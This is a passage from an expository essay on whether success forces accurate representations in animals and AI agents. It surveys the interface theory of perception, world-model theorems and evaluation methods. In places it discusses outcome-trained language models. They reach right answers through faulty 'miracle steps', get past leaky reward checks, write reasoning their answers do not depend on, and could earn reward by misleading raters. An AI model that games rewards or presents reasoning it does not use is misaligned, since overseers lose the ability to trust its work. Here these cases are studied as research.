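The tie breaks if the payoffs change. Suppose food A loses most of its value and is now worth 2. The animal with the probabilities can work out that percept 1 is worth about 3.6 and percept 2 only 3.0, so it switches to percept 1. The animal with two stored numbers keeps choosing percept 2 until learning or evolution corrects them. Prakash and colleagues argue that their theorem also covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment. This assumes that an animal using the fitness strategy always has the current average payoffs, and one way to get them is to calculate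 them from accurate probabilities.

### Whether payoffs preserve structure

Edelman, in a reply to Hoffman and his co-authors, accepts that percepts need not resemble their objects but argues that selection should favour accuracy about relations. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), Prakash, Fields and colleagues argue that selection does not favour this kind of accuracy either.

They imagine a creature that sees only two shades of grey and eats a single resource. If more of the resource is always better, the creature benefits from seeing large amounts as light grey and small amounts as dark grey, which preserves their order. If a medium amount is best, it benefits more from seeing medium amounts as light grey and both small and large amounts as dark grey. The shades then no longer follow the order of amounts, because dark grey can mean either more or less than light grey.

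Prakash and colleagues calculate how many payoff functions preserve the order, counting only functions that reach the highest payoff in at least one state. With four amounts and four payoff levels, there are 175 such functions. In 39 of them (22 percent), the payoff only rises or only falls as the amount increases, with ties allowed. With ten amounts and ten levels, the share is about 1 in 67,000. They prove that the share approaches zero as the numbers of amounts and levels grow, and prove similar results for structures that describe rearrangements of objects, rotations and probabilities. They conclude that selection almost surely makes our perception of all four structures inaccurate.

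This count gives every payoff function equal weight, including those in which the payoff jumps at random from one amount to the next. Prakash and colleagues defend equal weighting as the only unbiased choice and argue that any other would need a justification from natural selection. But chemistry provides one, because a body responds in almost the same way to 20 and 21 grams of salt. A payoff function that rises smoothly to a peak and then falls doesn't preserve order, but it gives similar payoffs to similar amounts. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that structures involving distance still need study.

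The inference from payoffs to percepts is also doubtful. If the creature had a third shade, it could see small, medium and large amounts as dark, middle and light grey and feed wherever it saw middle grey. It would get the same payoff as the creature with the scrambled shades and would also perceive the order of the amounts correctly. The scrambled version has an advantage only if a third shade is unavailable or requires too many resources.

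### Combined signals, several goals and changing conditions

Several replies describe conditions in which an animal needs more than a record of payoffs. According to Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, Martínez (2019) considered information that is useful only when an animal combines several signals. For example, suppose berries are safe if they are red and soft or green and hard, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither colour nor softness helps alone, because half the berries of each colour are safe, as are half the soft ones and half the hard ones. An animal that judged each signal by its own payoff would ignore both, and half the berries it ate would be poisonous. It needs senses that register both signals, although its final percept could still be just "safe" or "unsafe".

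Berke and colleagues (2022) used simulations to link accurate perception to changing goals in animals whose perceptual system stays the same. For example, suppose the two-shade creature also builds nests from the resource and needs as much of it as possible. The shades that help it feed would hinder its nest-building, because dark grey may mean a huge supply or almost none. Three shades, one for each level, would serve both goals.

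Under this argument, the creature has to tell the levels apart, but its three shades don't have to follow the order of the amounts. The argument also assumes that the creature's perception stays the same when its goal changes. If it changed, two shades would be enough, because the creature could use one scheme for feeding and another for building. In the defenders' models, payoffs can depend on an animal's state and on what it is doing, but each theorem considers only one state and one kind of action at a time.

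Angelucci and colleagues (2021) studied changing environments, as did Mattes (2026), using the code and data from Berke and colleagues. In the food example, a change in the value of food A was enough to put the animal with only two stored numbers at a disadvantage. How much this matters in nature depends on how often payoffs change and how quickly animals can relearn them. If payoffs rarely change, evolution may still favour the simpler representation.

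### Moving through space

Models used to argue that evolution favours distorted perception usually give an animal one simple choice, such as which territory to take. Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that this is why accuracy seems unnecessary. An animal also has to control its limbs, grasp food, notice moving objects while it is moving itself, and anticipate where things will fall. These actions all depend on the same surrounding space, and Worden argues that "fitness needs truth" because no collection of shortcuts could guide them all.

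He accepts that shortcuts are enough for many other decisions. Male jewel beetles, for instance, may try to mate with beer bottles, but their crude rule for recognising females can persist if bottles are rare. He also thinks people perceive their inner feelings more like icons than like accurate reports.

Worden's direct evidence is limited. He describes as informal the observation that even tiny insects land precisely on irregular surfaces. He also wrote a program that calculates how well simulated bees and bats could locate objects from their own movement. Small random errors in remembered positions made their tracking much worse, which suggests that precision matters, but the program doesn't pit accurate animals against distorted ones. (The paper also makes the unorthodox proposal that brains store spatial information in a wave, but his reply to the interface theory doesn't depend on it.)

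Worden's argument also doesn't require the internal map to look like the space outside, and he notes that all known neural encodings of space are highly distorted. The distortion is only a re-encoding if the systems that control the limbs can fully adjust for it. But the map must keep the information about distances and directions on which the animal's movements depend. The argument is a serious problem for the interface theory's claim about space, but it leaves open whether space has further properties that our percepts misrepresent.

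### Using evolution to doubt perception

Critics also ask whether the theory undermines itself, since biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils, bodies and DNA. Hoffman and Prakash reply that natural selection is an abstract process of variation, selection and retention, which can operate even if organisms and DNA are not as we perceive them.

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* suggests that measurements of things such as salt, water and oxygen may only relate some of our perceptions to others. This protects the theorems better than the examples, because the evidence that real payoffs are highest at intermediate amounts comes from such measurements. If the measurements reveal nothing about the structure of the world, they cannot show that real payoffs fail to preserve that structure. The argument would then depend entirely on giving every possible payoff function equal weight.

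## When outcomes do force an accurate representation

In the simulations by Berke and colleagues, changing goals made more accurate perception useful to animals, and the same reasoning applies to other learners. Each new question can split a learner's equivalence class, so a rich enough set of questions may leave only the truth and its re-encodings. In the four-state world, for example, only the grouping 0123, which keeps every state separate, allows a perfect score on both the left bit and the right bit.

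Several theorems extend this result to much larger worlds, showing that a learner can do well across a wide enough range of situations only if its behaviour contains an accurate model of the world. These theorems are the strongest reason to expect accurate representations in very capable systems, but each has conditions that ordinary training may not meet.

### Decisions in a changed world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and receives a score. A causal model of the agent's world consists of a graph of which variables directly influence which, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. Someone then changes the world, for example by fixing a variable at one value, shifting all its values, or choosing between such changes at random. The agent knows what the change is but cannot practise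 before it decides.

The theorem has four main conditions:

1. The agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible expected score) is at most *δ* after every change of this kind, including changes to variables it cannot observe.
2. The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score.
3. No single policy is best for every distribution of the variables.
4. The model includes every common cause of its variables, and the scoring rule is known.

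Under these conditions, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. If *δ* is zero, the model is exact. If *δ* is small, the possible error in each probability grows in proportion to *δ*, and the recovered graph may leave out weak influences. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a slightly inaccurate causal model can keep its regret small.

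The theorem covers "almost all" environments. The exceptions need finely tuned probabilities. For example, a variable might affect the spread of the scores but never their average. An agent that cares only about the average has no reason to know about such a variable.

### How a change of mind reveals a probability

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through a small example of the method behind the theorem. The version below uses the paper's numbers with an invented story.

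A traffic app announces "clear" or "jam" for a bridge and scores 1 if it is right. The bridge is clear 70 percent of the time when few drivers are on the road and jammed 90 percent of the time when many are. An observer doesn't know these figures but can control the traffic and watch what the app announces.

Suppose the observer keeps the number of drivers low with probability *q* and otherwise blocks the bridge, which guarantees a jam. The app knows *q*. The bridge is clear with probability 0.7*q*, so a perfect app announces "clear" only when 0.7*q* is more than 1/2, that is, when *q* is more than 5/7. An observer who finds this switching point can recover the 0.7 by dividing 1/2 by 5/7.

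The observer then repeats the test with many drivers, this time keeping the bridge clear whenever the first change doesn't happen. The app switches at *q* = 5/9, from which the observer can work out the 90 percent. Because the observer set the number of drivers and jams are more likely with many drivers than with few, the number of drivers must influence jams.

An app with the wrong probabilities would switch at the wrong point and score lower. The medical system that had learned model B also fails the theorem's first condition, because it chose the worse treatment once patients took a second drug.

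### When the agent affects its own score

Announcing "clear" might attract drivers to the bridge, which would break the second condition. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that agents able to adapt to such changes must still have learned a causal model. (Mediation here means that a decision affects the score by way of the environment.)

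Their earlier workshop paper gives an algorithm for recovering the model under demanding assumptions. The agent has to be perfect after every change. The observer has to know the full list of variables, the scoring rule, the direct connections around the decision, and the probabilities of anything the decision directly affects. In the bridge example, the algorithm can recover how traffic causes jams, but the observer has to already know how an announcement affects traffic. This is a large gap, because the agent's effect on its environment distinguishes these tasks from the earlier ones.

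The workshop paper also claims that one robust agent is enough to recover the complete causal model and find the best policies for every other agent in the same environment. The later paper limits this claim to certain conditions.

### Goals that take many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the world fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and its rules never change. The agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of *δ* if, for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

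Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate *p̂* of every transition probability *p*, meaning the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is limited by

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

To see where this comes from, take a robot that presses a lift button. The lift opens at once with probability 0.3, which the observer wants to discover. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can reach in either of two ways:

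- Turn left first, then press the button ten times and have the lift open at once at most *k* times.
- Turn right first, then press the button ten times and have the lift open at once more than *k* times.

Between presses the robot can go anywhere, but it has to return to the lift, and it cannot change how the lift behaves. Its first turn therefore amounts to a prediction of how often the lift will open. The observer asks about each value of *k*, one at a time.

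| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at *k* = 3. Dividing 3 by the number of presses gives an estimate of 0.3, which is exactly right in this case.

Now suppose the robot has a failure rate of 0.5, so it only has to achieve half of the best possible chance. At *k* = 2 it may already turn left, because 38 percent is more than half of 62 percent. At *k* = 3 it may still turn right, because 35 percent is more than half of 65 percent. At *k* = 4 it has to turn left. The observer's estimate could therefore be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

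Longer goals narrow this range. Each press adds two sub-goals (return and press, then get the required result) and the first turn adds one, so a goal with ten presses has depth 21.

| Presses | Goal depth | Possible estimates with a failure rate of 0.5 | Largest error the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.294 to 0.306 | 0.02 |

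For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer. A robot that succeeds only half as often as the best possible robot must still have precise information about the lift if it can do so on goals with thousands of steps. When the failure rate is small and the goals are long, the error shrinks faster, roughly as *δ*/√*n* plus a term proportional to 1/*n*.

The error can still be large relative to the probability of a rare event. If the lift fell down the shaft once in 1,000 presses, even a perfect robot would bet on "no falls" for any goal with fewer than 693 presses. An observer who used only these shorter goals would estimate the probability of a fall as zero. So a competent agent with short goals may know nothing about rare disasters.

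### Why short-sighted agents escape

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no model of this kind if every goal must be reached immediately after its first action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If pressing the button works better than knocking on the door, the agent should press the button whether the chances are 90 and 10 percent or 31 and 30 percent.

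The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so any policy is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. The agent's choices therefore can't rule out any value between 0 and 1 for any of them. This fits Worden's point about evolutionary models that give an animal only one simple choice.

### What it means to contain a model

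These theorems are about the information in an agent's behaviour as a whole, not how the agent stores it. Suppose the umbrella learner with offsetting errors scales every new loss in the same way as the old ones, so it always chooses as the accurate learner does. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1, both learners start carrying an umbrella when the loss from getting wet reaches 4. An observer who calculated the chance of rain from these unscaled losses would get 20 percent, which is correct, but the distorted learner stores 40 percent.

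So an agent can contain an accurate model, in the theorems' sense, without believing it. Richens and colleagues similarly say they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. If an agent plans well by the standards of its own beliefs, asking the same questions recovers those beliefs instead, whether they are true or false.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always change together. An agent that can predict both can pursue any goal in the room without knowing which one causes the other. But if someone holds a match to the thermometer, the agent needs to know which causes which to predict whether the room's temperature will change too.

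The recovery method was tested on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the method would be accurate. A simplified version still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became capable of longer goals. However, these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the method can extract an existing model, but not that agents trained without an explicit model develop one.

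### Average performance and memory

An agent that does well on average may still fail badly at particular goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results for such agents, including those that choose partly at random. The proofs again use bets. If an agent bets for or against an event with probability *u*, its regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is

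regret = *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

where *w* is the probability that it makes the worse bet and *m* is the distance between *u* and 1/2. For an event with a probability of 80 percent, a regret of 3 percent means that the agent makes the worse bet only 4 percent of the time. For an event with a probability of 51 percent, the same regret allows it to make the worse bet about three-quarters of the time. Good performance therefore reveals what an agent knows only when the right bet matters.

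In a fully visible environment, low average regret again leads to approximately correct transition probabilities, but the result is weaker than for an agent with a guaranteed success rate on every goal. The limit on that agent's error shrinks to zero as the goals get longer, whereas one part of Nayebi's limit always stays larger than the average regret.

Nayebi also covers partially observed environments, which Richens and colleagues had left open. Suppose a robot must remember whether someone put keys in the left drawer, and both drawers are now closed. The keys are in the left drawer with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another. If the robot's memory is the same after both, it must bet the same way both times, and its regret over the two histories averages at least 37.5 percent. A robot that does better must remember something that distinguishes the histories.

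Bets for or against the keys still don't reveal the exact probability. The best bet is the same at 60 as at 90 percent, and Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bets match in every possible test but the probabilities differ. Comparing the keys with lotteries removes this ambiguity. Suppose the true probability is 73 percent and the robot can bet on the keys or on a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries, at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 percent, a perfect robot prefers the keys to the first seven. This gives an estimate of 70 percent, and more lotteries would make it more precise. If the robot's average regret is 1 percent, the typical error with ten lotteries could be as large as 15 percentage points.

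### Representations inside a predictor

All these results recover a model from behaviour. For some predictors, the outputs also determine the internal representation itself. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a family that includes many image classifiers and language models. The network turns an input *x* into a list of *M* numbers, *f*(*x*), and has another list, *g*(*y*), for each possible label or next word *y*. It gives *y* a probability proportional to

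exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*))

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If *y*₀ is any reference label, then

log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₀ | *x*) = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀))

The left side is a difference between two logits, so it depends only on the outputs. *M* suitable labels give *M* equations for the *M* numbers in *f*(*x*). If two networks have the same outputs for every input, both satisfy these equations, each with its own *g*, so an invertible linear map turns one network's representation into the other's. The networks are then re-encodings of each other, in the sense used for the two heated rooms.

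The proof requires both the input lists and the label lists to vary in all *M* directions, which is called the diversity condition. If no label used some direction, the network could store anything there without affecting its outputs, like the false pressure in the boiler. Language models usually have enough labels to meet the condition. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than the number of entries in each of its internal lists.

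The result covers only the last internal layer. It implies that, up to re-encoding, this layer's representation of an input contains only the relative probabilities of the labels. In the lattice world, the three middle positions allow the same next moves. If those moves also have the same probabilities in all three, a perfect predictor that meets the condition has the same final representation for all of them, so it has to track the marker's position somewhere else.

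### Nearly equal outputs

Real networks never have exactly the same outputs. A common measure of how much two distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ *p*(*y*) × log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks can have a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes and still have very different representations. Suppose two networks see a photograph of a cat:

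| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 99.98% | 0.019% | 0.001% |
| Network B | 99.98% | 0.001% | 0.019% |

The KL divergence is only about 0.0005, because the networks differ only on labels to which both assign very low probabilities. Yet A assigns "dog" 19 times the probability of "ship", and B does the reverse. A's representation of the photograph may therefore lie close to its representations of dogs, and B's close to its representations of ships. If both networks made these two labels 100 times less probable, the KL divergence would fall by a factor of 100 and the ratios would stay the same.

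The general proof uses the same idea. Nielsen and colleagues arrange the labels around a circle in one network and shuffle them in the other, then make the label lists longer, which makes both networks more confident. In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the correlation between the two representations stayed near zero. The training loss of both networks can also approach its minimum, so a near-minimal loss doesn't guarantee similar representations either.

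Comparing logits instead of probabilities addresses the problem, because the linear relation between representations is a relation between logits. Network A's logit for a dog relative to a ship is about 2.9 and network B's is about −2.9, however confident they are. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance as the largest disagreement between the networks' log probabilities across inputs and labels, after scaling by how much each network's values vary. If this distance is at most *ε*, the dissimilarity between suitably transformed versions of the two representations is at most 2*Mε*, on a scale where 0 means that they differ at most by rotation and rescaling.

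The guarantee is weak for large networks. A dissimilarity of 1 means no resemblance, so the bound is informative only if *ε* is less than 1/(2*M*). This threshold is 0.25 for a representation with two numbers and 0.0005 for one with a thousand. The bound also requires comparing nearly every label, including those with tiny probabilities that ordinary training hardly affects.

Nielsen and colleagues found similar differences in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Two copies trained with different random seeds had losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Each network's final representation had only two dimensions, so all ten categories had to fit on a plane. The KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their outputs differed substantially despite their nearly equal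 losses.

### When all information must pass through one state

The keys result has a condition that is easy to miss. The robot's past can affect its bets only through its memory. If the robot could also watch a recording of the room, its memory could be blank and its bets would still be right. This condition is called strict mediation: the past affects the outputs only through the state in question. (It has nothing to do with whether an agent's decisions affect its score.)

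Suppose a network has the same internal state after two histories, and only that state affects what it does next. It must then make the same predictions after both, for every possible continuation. If the correct predictions differ for any continuation, the network gets at least one of them wrong. A perfect predictor of this kind therefore has to distinguish every pair of histories with different futures. But prediction alone doesn't force it to use the same state for histories with the same future.

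Networks that update a running summary meet the condition if the summary is all they carry forward. A transformer generally doesn't, because it also has access to earlier inputs, so any one of its internal states may leave out facts that are available elsewhere. This fits the lattice results from the inductive bias probe, where the transformer was the worst of the five networks at distinguishing positions, although it was not the worst in Othello.

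Strict mediation also matters when examining a single layer. If a transformer predicts perfectly but one layer lacks some fact about the world, the fact may be in another layer or at an earlier position. Even when a layer does contain the fact, good predictions don't show that the transformer relies on that layer to make them.

### Whether large models converge

If performing well requires an accurate representation, different models should become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that general pressures on learning push models towards a shared statistical model of reality.

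Nayebi describes one way this could happen. If two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither remembers more than those tests require, their memories must be identical except for labeling. Nayebi also cites studies that found similarities between artificial networks and brain areas involved in vision, hearing, movement, memory and language. Nielsen and colleagues found supporting evidence in a small experiment. They trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 units on artificial data, using 20 random seeds for each width, and the wider networks had outputs and representations more similar to each other.

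Other evidence counts against convergence. The CIFAR-10 copies differed in which categories they placed near each other, and the two skull networks produced the same picture in very different ways. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that better object-recognition models often match human judgments less closely, which also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, at least if people are among the systems that should converge.

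Two networks can look alike by one measure of similarity and different by another. Some measures are unaffected by any linear map, so a stretched or sheared representation counts as unchanged. Others are unaffected only by rotations and uniform scaling, and researchers still disagree about which measure is best. The evidence makes partial convergence plausible, especially for large networks trained on similar data, but it doesn't show that all good models end up with the same representation.

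Even complete convergence would not prove accuracy, just as agreement between retrained copies does not. Suppose many learners in the four-state world have to report the left bit, and each remembers as little as possible. They will all end up with the grouping 0011. Their representations match exactly, as Nayebi's theorem requires, but none of the learners can report the right bit.

Agreement between models is better evidence of accuracy when they learned from different sources. If one model learned from photographs and another from text, a fault in the cameras could not explain their agreement. But people tend to photograph and write about the same things, so both models could still share people's oversights and misunderstandings.

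### What real training leaves out

The strongest theorems assume that the agent performs well after every change to the world, or on every goal up to a given depth. Nobody can check this directly in a large environment, so the limits of finite testing still apply. Observers who assume it without checking rule out the distorted agents in advance.

Recovering a model takes many goals, though not every possible one. Recovering one transition probability with *N* attempts takes about *N* composite goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so 100 attempts at each would take about 200,000 goals. The real world has far more states, people can't see all of them, and its rules may change during the tests.

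Nayebi's results are easier to apply, because an examiner can estimate average regret from a random sample of tests. Their conclusion is narrower, though, because it covers only distinctions that those tests make important. A distinction that matters in one test out of a million has almost no effect on average regret.

Training data may also make the required competence impossible. Richens and Everitt consider a program that learns to predict one variable from another, such as a disease from a symptom. Suppose the disease causes the symptom. Ordinary records show how often the two occur together, but without further assumptions the same records would fit a world in which the symptom causes the disease. If a new drug suppresses the symptom, the program should ignore the symptom when it estimates the chance of disease. If the symptom instead caused the disease, the program should lower its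 estimate. No training method can guarantee the right response in both worlds from those records alone. The theorem then gives reason to expect that the program will sometimes fail when the world changes, but no reason to expect that it has an accurate causal model.

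## Evidence that can separate equivalent representations

When several representations fit the observed outcomes equally well, an examiner needs other evidence to tell them apart. The examiner can test the learner in new situations, score the steps it takes to reach an answer, or examine its internal states. The examiner can also rely on assumptions about how the learner works. Which of these helps depends on why the representations fit equally well.

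### Choosing the experiment

The most useful new test is the one on which the tied candidates disagree most. In the four-state world, nine pairs of grouping and read-out report the left bit perfectly when state 11 never occurs in training. Suppose all nine are equally likely, and let *p* be the share of them that predict one of a test's two possible results. On average, the test then gives the examiner

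−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits of information. This is zero if all the candidates predict the same result, and highest, at 1 bit, if they split evenly. Some of the tests in the table set a new task, for which the learner acquires a new read-out while its grouping stays the same. (The inductive bias probe works in a similar way.)

| Test | How the nine candidates split | Information (bits) |
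|---|---|---|
| Ask for the left bit in state 10 | 9 to 0 | 0 |
| See whether the learner can learn to tell 10 from 11 | 7 to 2 | 0.76 |
| See whether the learner can learn to tell 00 from 01 | 5 to 4 | 0.99 |
| Ask for the left bit in state 11 | 5 to 4 | 0.99 |

One question about state 11 would rule out about half the candidates, but more questions about state 10 would rule out none. If the learner answers correctly about state 11, four candidates remain, with the groupings 0011, 0012, 0122 and 0123. No question about the left bit can separate these. Testing whether the learner can tell 00 from 01 leaves two, and then testing whether it can tell 10 from 11 leaves one.

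This only works if the list includes the right candidate. Suppose the examiner assumes that the learner has exactly two categories. Then only 0010 and 0011 fit the training record, and a correct answer in state 11 leaves only 0011. If the learner really uses 0122, the examiner will wrongly conclude that the learner can't tell 00 from 01, and nothing in the record will contradict that conclusion.

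Nobody can list every candidate for a large network, but researchers can train a varied set. Teney and colleagues used a penalty to make their image models rely on different features. A model's input gradient describes how much its output would change if each part of the image changed slightly. For two models with gradients *a* and *b*, the penalty is

cos²(angle between *a* and *b*)

which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. Models could satisfy this by reacting to meaningless changes, such as those in isolated pixels, so another penalty keeps the gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary.

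An examiner can then look for images on which the models' predictions differ, but the method doesn't show which model, if any, is right. Teney and colleagues note that someone still has to supply a way to choose, such as labelled images from new conditions or expert knowledge.

### Setting actions from outside

Some candidates disagree only about what would happen if someone intervened. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, discuss this problem for programs that predict what a robot will see. They distinguish two probabilities:

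Pr(future | history) and Pr(future | history, do(actions))

Here "do" means that someone sets the actions from outside. A program that learns only from recordings, like the world-action models trained on demonstrations, may be right about the probability without "do" and wrong about the probability with "do".

In a direct test, researchers return the robot to the same starting point several times, try a different action each time and compare the results with the program's predictions. Such data are much harder to collect than ordinary video. Yu, Zhang and colleagues suggest this is one reason researchers often judge these programs by how realistic their videos look, even when they intend to use them for planning.

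Interventions would settle the question about the freight planner's avoided route, but they may be too expensive or dangerous in other cases. They also can't separate a reversed planner and reward from the true pair, because both pairs produce the same behavior in every situation. And if a thief has rigged the camera in the vault, a new experiment recorded by that camera may be just as misleading as the earlier footage.

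### Scoring the steps

Another way to widen the regime is to examine how a learner reaches its answers. Outcome-based feedback scores only the final result, while process-based feedback scores each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school maths problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters.

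One version of the model was given five worked solutions and then learned only from whether its final answers were correct. Another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Human raters then looked for faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
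| Final answers only, with a reward model to choose among solutions | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Full solutions, with a reward model to choose among solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only, with a reward model for both training and choosing | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Without a reward model, the two versions got almost the same number of answers right, but faulty steps were much more common in the version trained only on answers. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that there are two days in a day and doubled the six to get the right answer, 12.

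The raters often disagreed about what counted as a fault. If we count only the faults that both raters marked, the rates for the versions without a reward model are 7.9 and 4.8 percent. If we count any fault that either rater marked, they are 31.7 and 18.0 percent. The first rate is higher either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The last row of the table is more favourable to outcome-based feedback. The reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether a solution would reach the right answer. It was trained only on labels from final answers, yet its predictions matched human judgments of the steps 85 percent of the time and those labels only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than computing the final answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad behaviour may be a good way to get a high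 score.

### When outcome rewards favour correct reasoning

Developers now often train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the final answer, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this training favours correct reasoning under one main condition.

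Let *α* be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, *β* the chance that faulty reasoning does, and *p* the share of attempts with correct reasoning. The training method they study compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. The average result, called the advantage, is

correct reasoning: (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ*

faulty reasoning: −*p*(*α* − *β*)/*σ*

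where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *α* is larger than *β*, training makes correct reasoning more common.

Suppose half the attempts use correct reasoning and half use faulty reasoning, and that 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second reach the right answer. Their average advantages are then about 0.61 and −0.61. If faulty reasoning also succeeded 90 percent of the time, both averages would be zero and the outcomes would favour neither kind. If it succeeded 95 percent of the time, training would favour faulty reasoning.

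Faulty reasoning that succeeds 30 percent of the time on average can also include a shortcut that succeeds much more often. Suppose 30 percent of the faulty attempts use a trick that always works on the training questions, and the rest always fail. The trick succeeds more often than correct reasoning, so training reinforces it more strongly, even though faulty reasoning as a whole becomes less common.

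Wen and colleagues also compared a trained 32-billion-parameter model with the model it started from. Earlier studies had found that the starting model could catch up if both had enough attempts at each question. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, the trained model stayed ahead for every number of attempts up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks, so the result depends partly on that judge.

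Other work shows how the condition can fail. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies right answers that a small outcome-trained model reached by faulty reasoning. In a "miracle step", the model goes through several confused steps and then suddenly writes the correct expression. In other cases it generalizes a rule from a few examples, or a wrong method happens to give the right number. One solution finds *x* = −5 when the true value is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value of *x*. Both values give the same answer, so the mistake does not affect the reward.

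Automatic checks can also accept wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward during training on programming tasks but failed further tests. The program was wrong in 1,342 of them (48 percent). Some of the others failed because the further tests were faulty or ran out of time. The paper describes the effect as selection rather than learning, so these results aren't evidence that the model had learned to fool the checks.

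### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Even correct steps do not prove that a model used them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests this by cutting off a model's written reasoning at each point and making it answer immediately. If the model is as likely to give its final answer after a few words of reasoning as after all of it, the rest had little effect. The paper also tests whether the reasoning is sufficient by giving it to another language model, with and without the question. If the second model's answer changes when it sees the question, the reasoning was incomplete.

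Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks. Training generally improved accuracy, but the answer's dependence on the reasoning fell in 19 tasks and the reasoning's sufficiency fell in 17. Both measures improved reliably only in tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. In tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. The model could apparently solve these tasks without written reasoning, so the reward put no pressure on what it wrote.

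Training the model on a small set of good solutions first helped, as did adding rewards for dependence and sufficiency. The added rewards preserved accuracy. The researchers tested only models with at most 7 billion parameters and no earlier training of this kind, so larger models may behave differently.

Written steps are outputs too, so scoring them adds more outcomes but doesn't directly reveal the internal state. Two learners can write the same correct steps even if only one of them relies on those steps. The judge also has to understand the steps, so this scoring won't work for the most complicated plans in the SmartVault.

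Uesato and colleagues point out another advantage of process-based feedback. If people score each action without waiting for its consequences, an action gets no higher score for misleading them later.

### Finding information and showing that a learner uses it

Examining internal states can reveal differences that never affect an output. A probe can show that a state contains some fact, but not that the learner uses it. The style label that Sevetlidis added to a classifier is an extreme case, because a probe could recover it perfectly even though the read-out did not use it.

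Researchers test for use with an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one input and record its internal state.
2. Run it on another input, but replace part of its internal state with the recorded values.
3. Check whether the output changes as it should if that part carries the fact in question.

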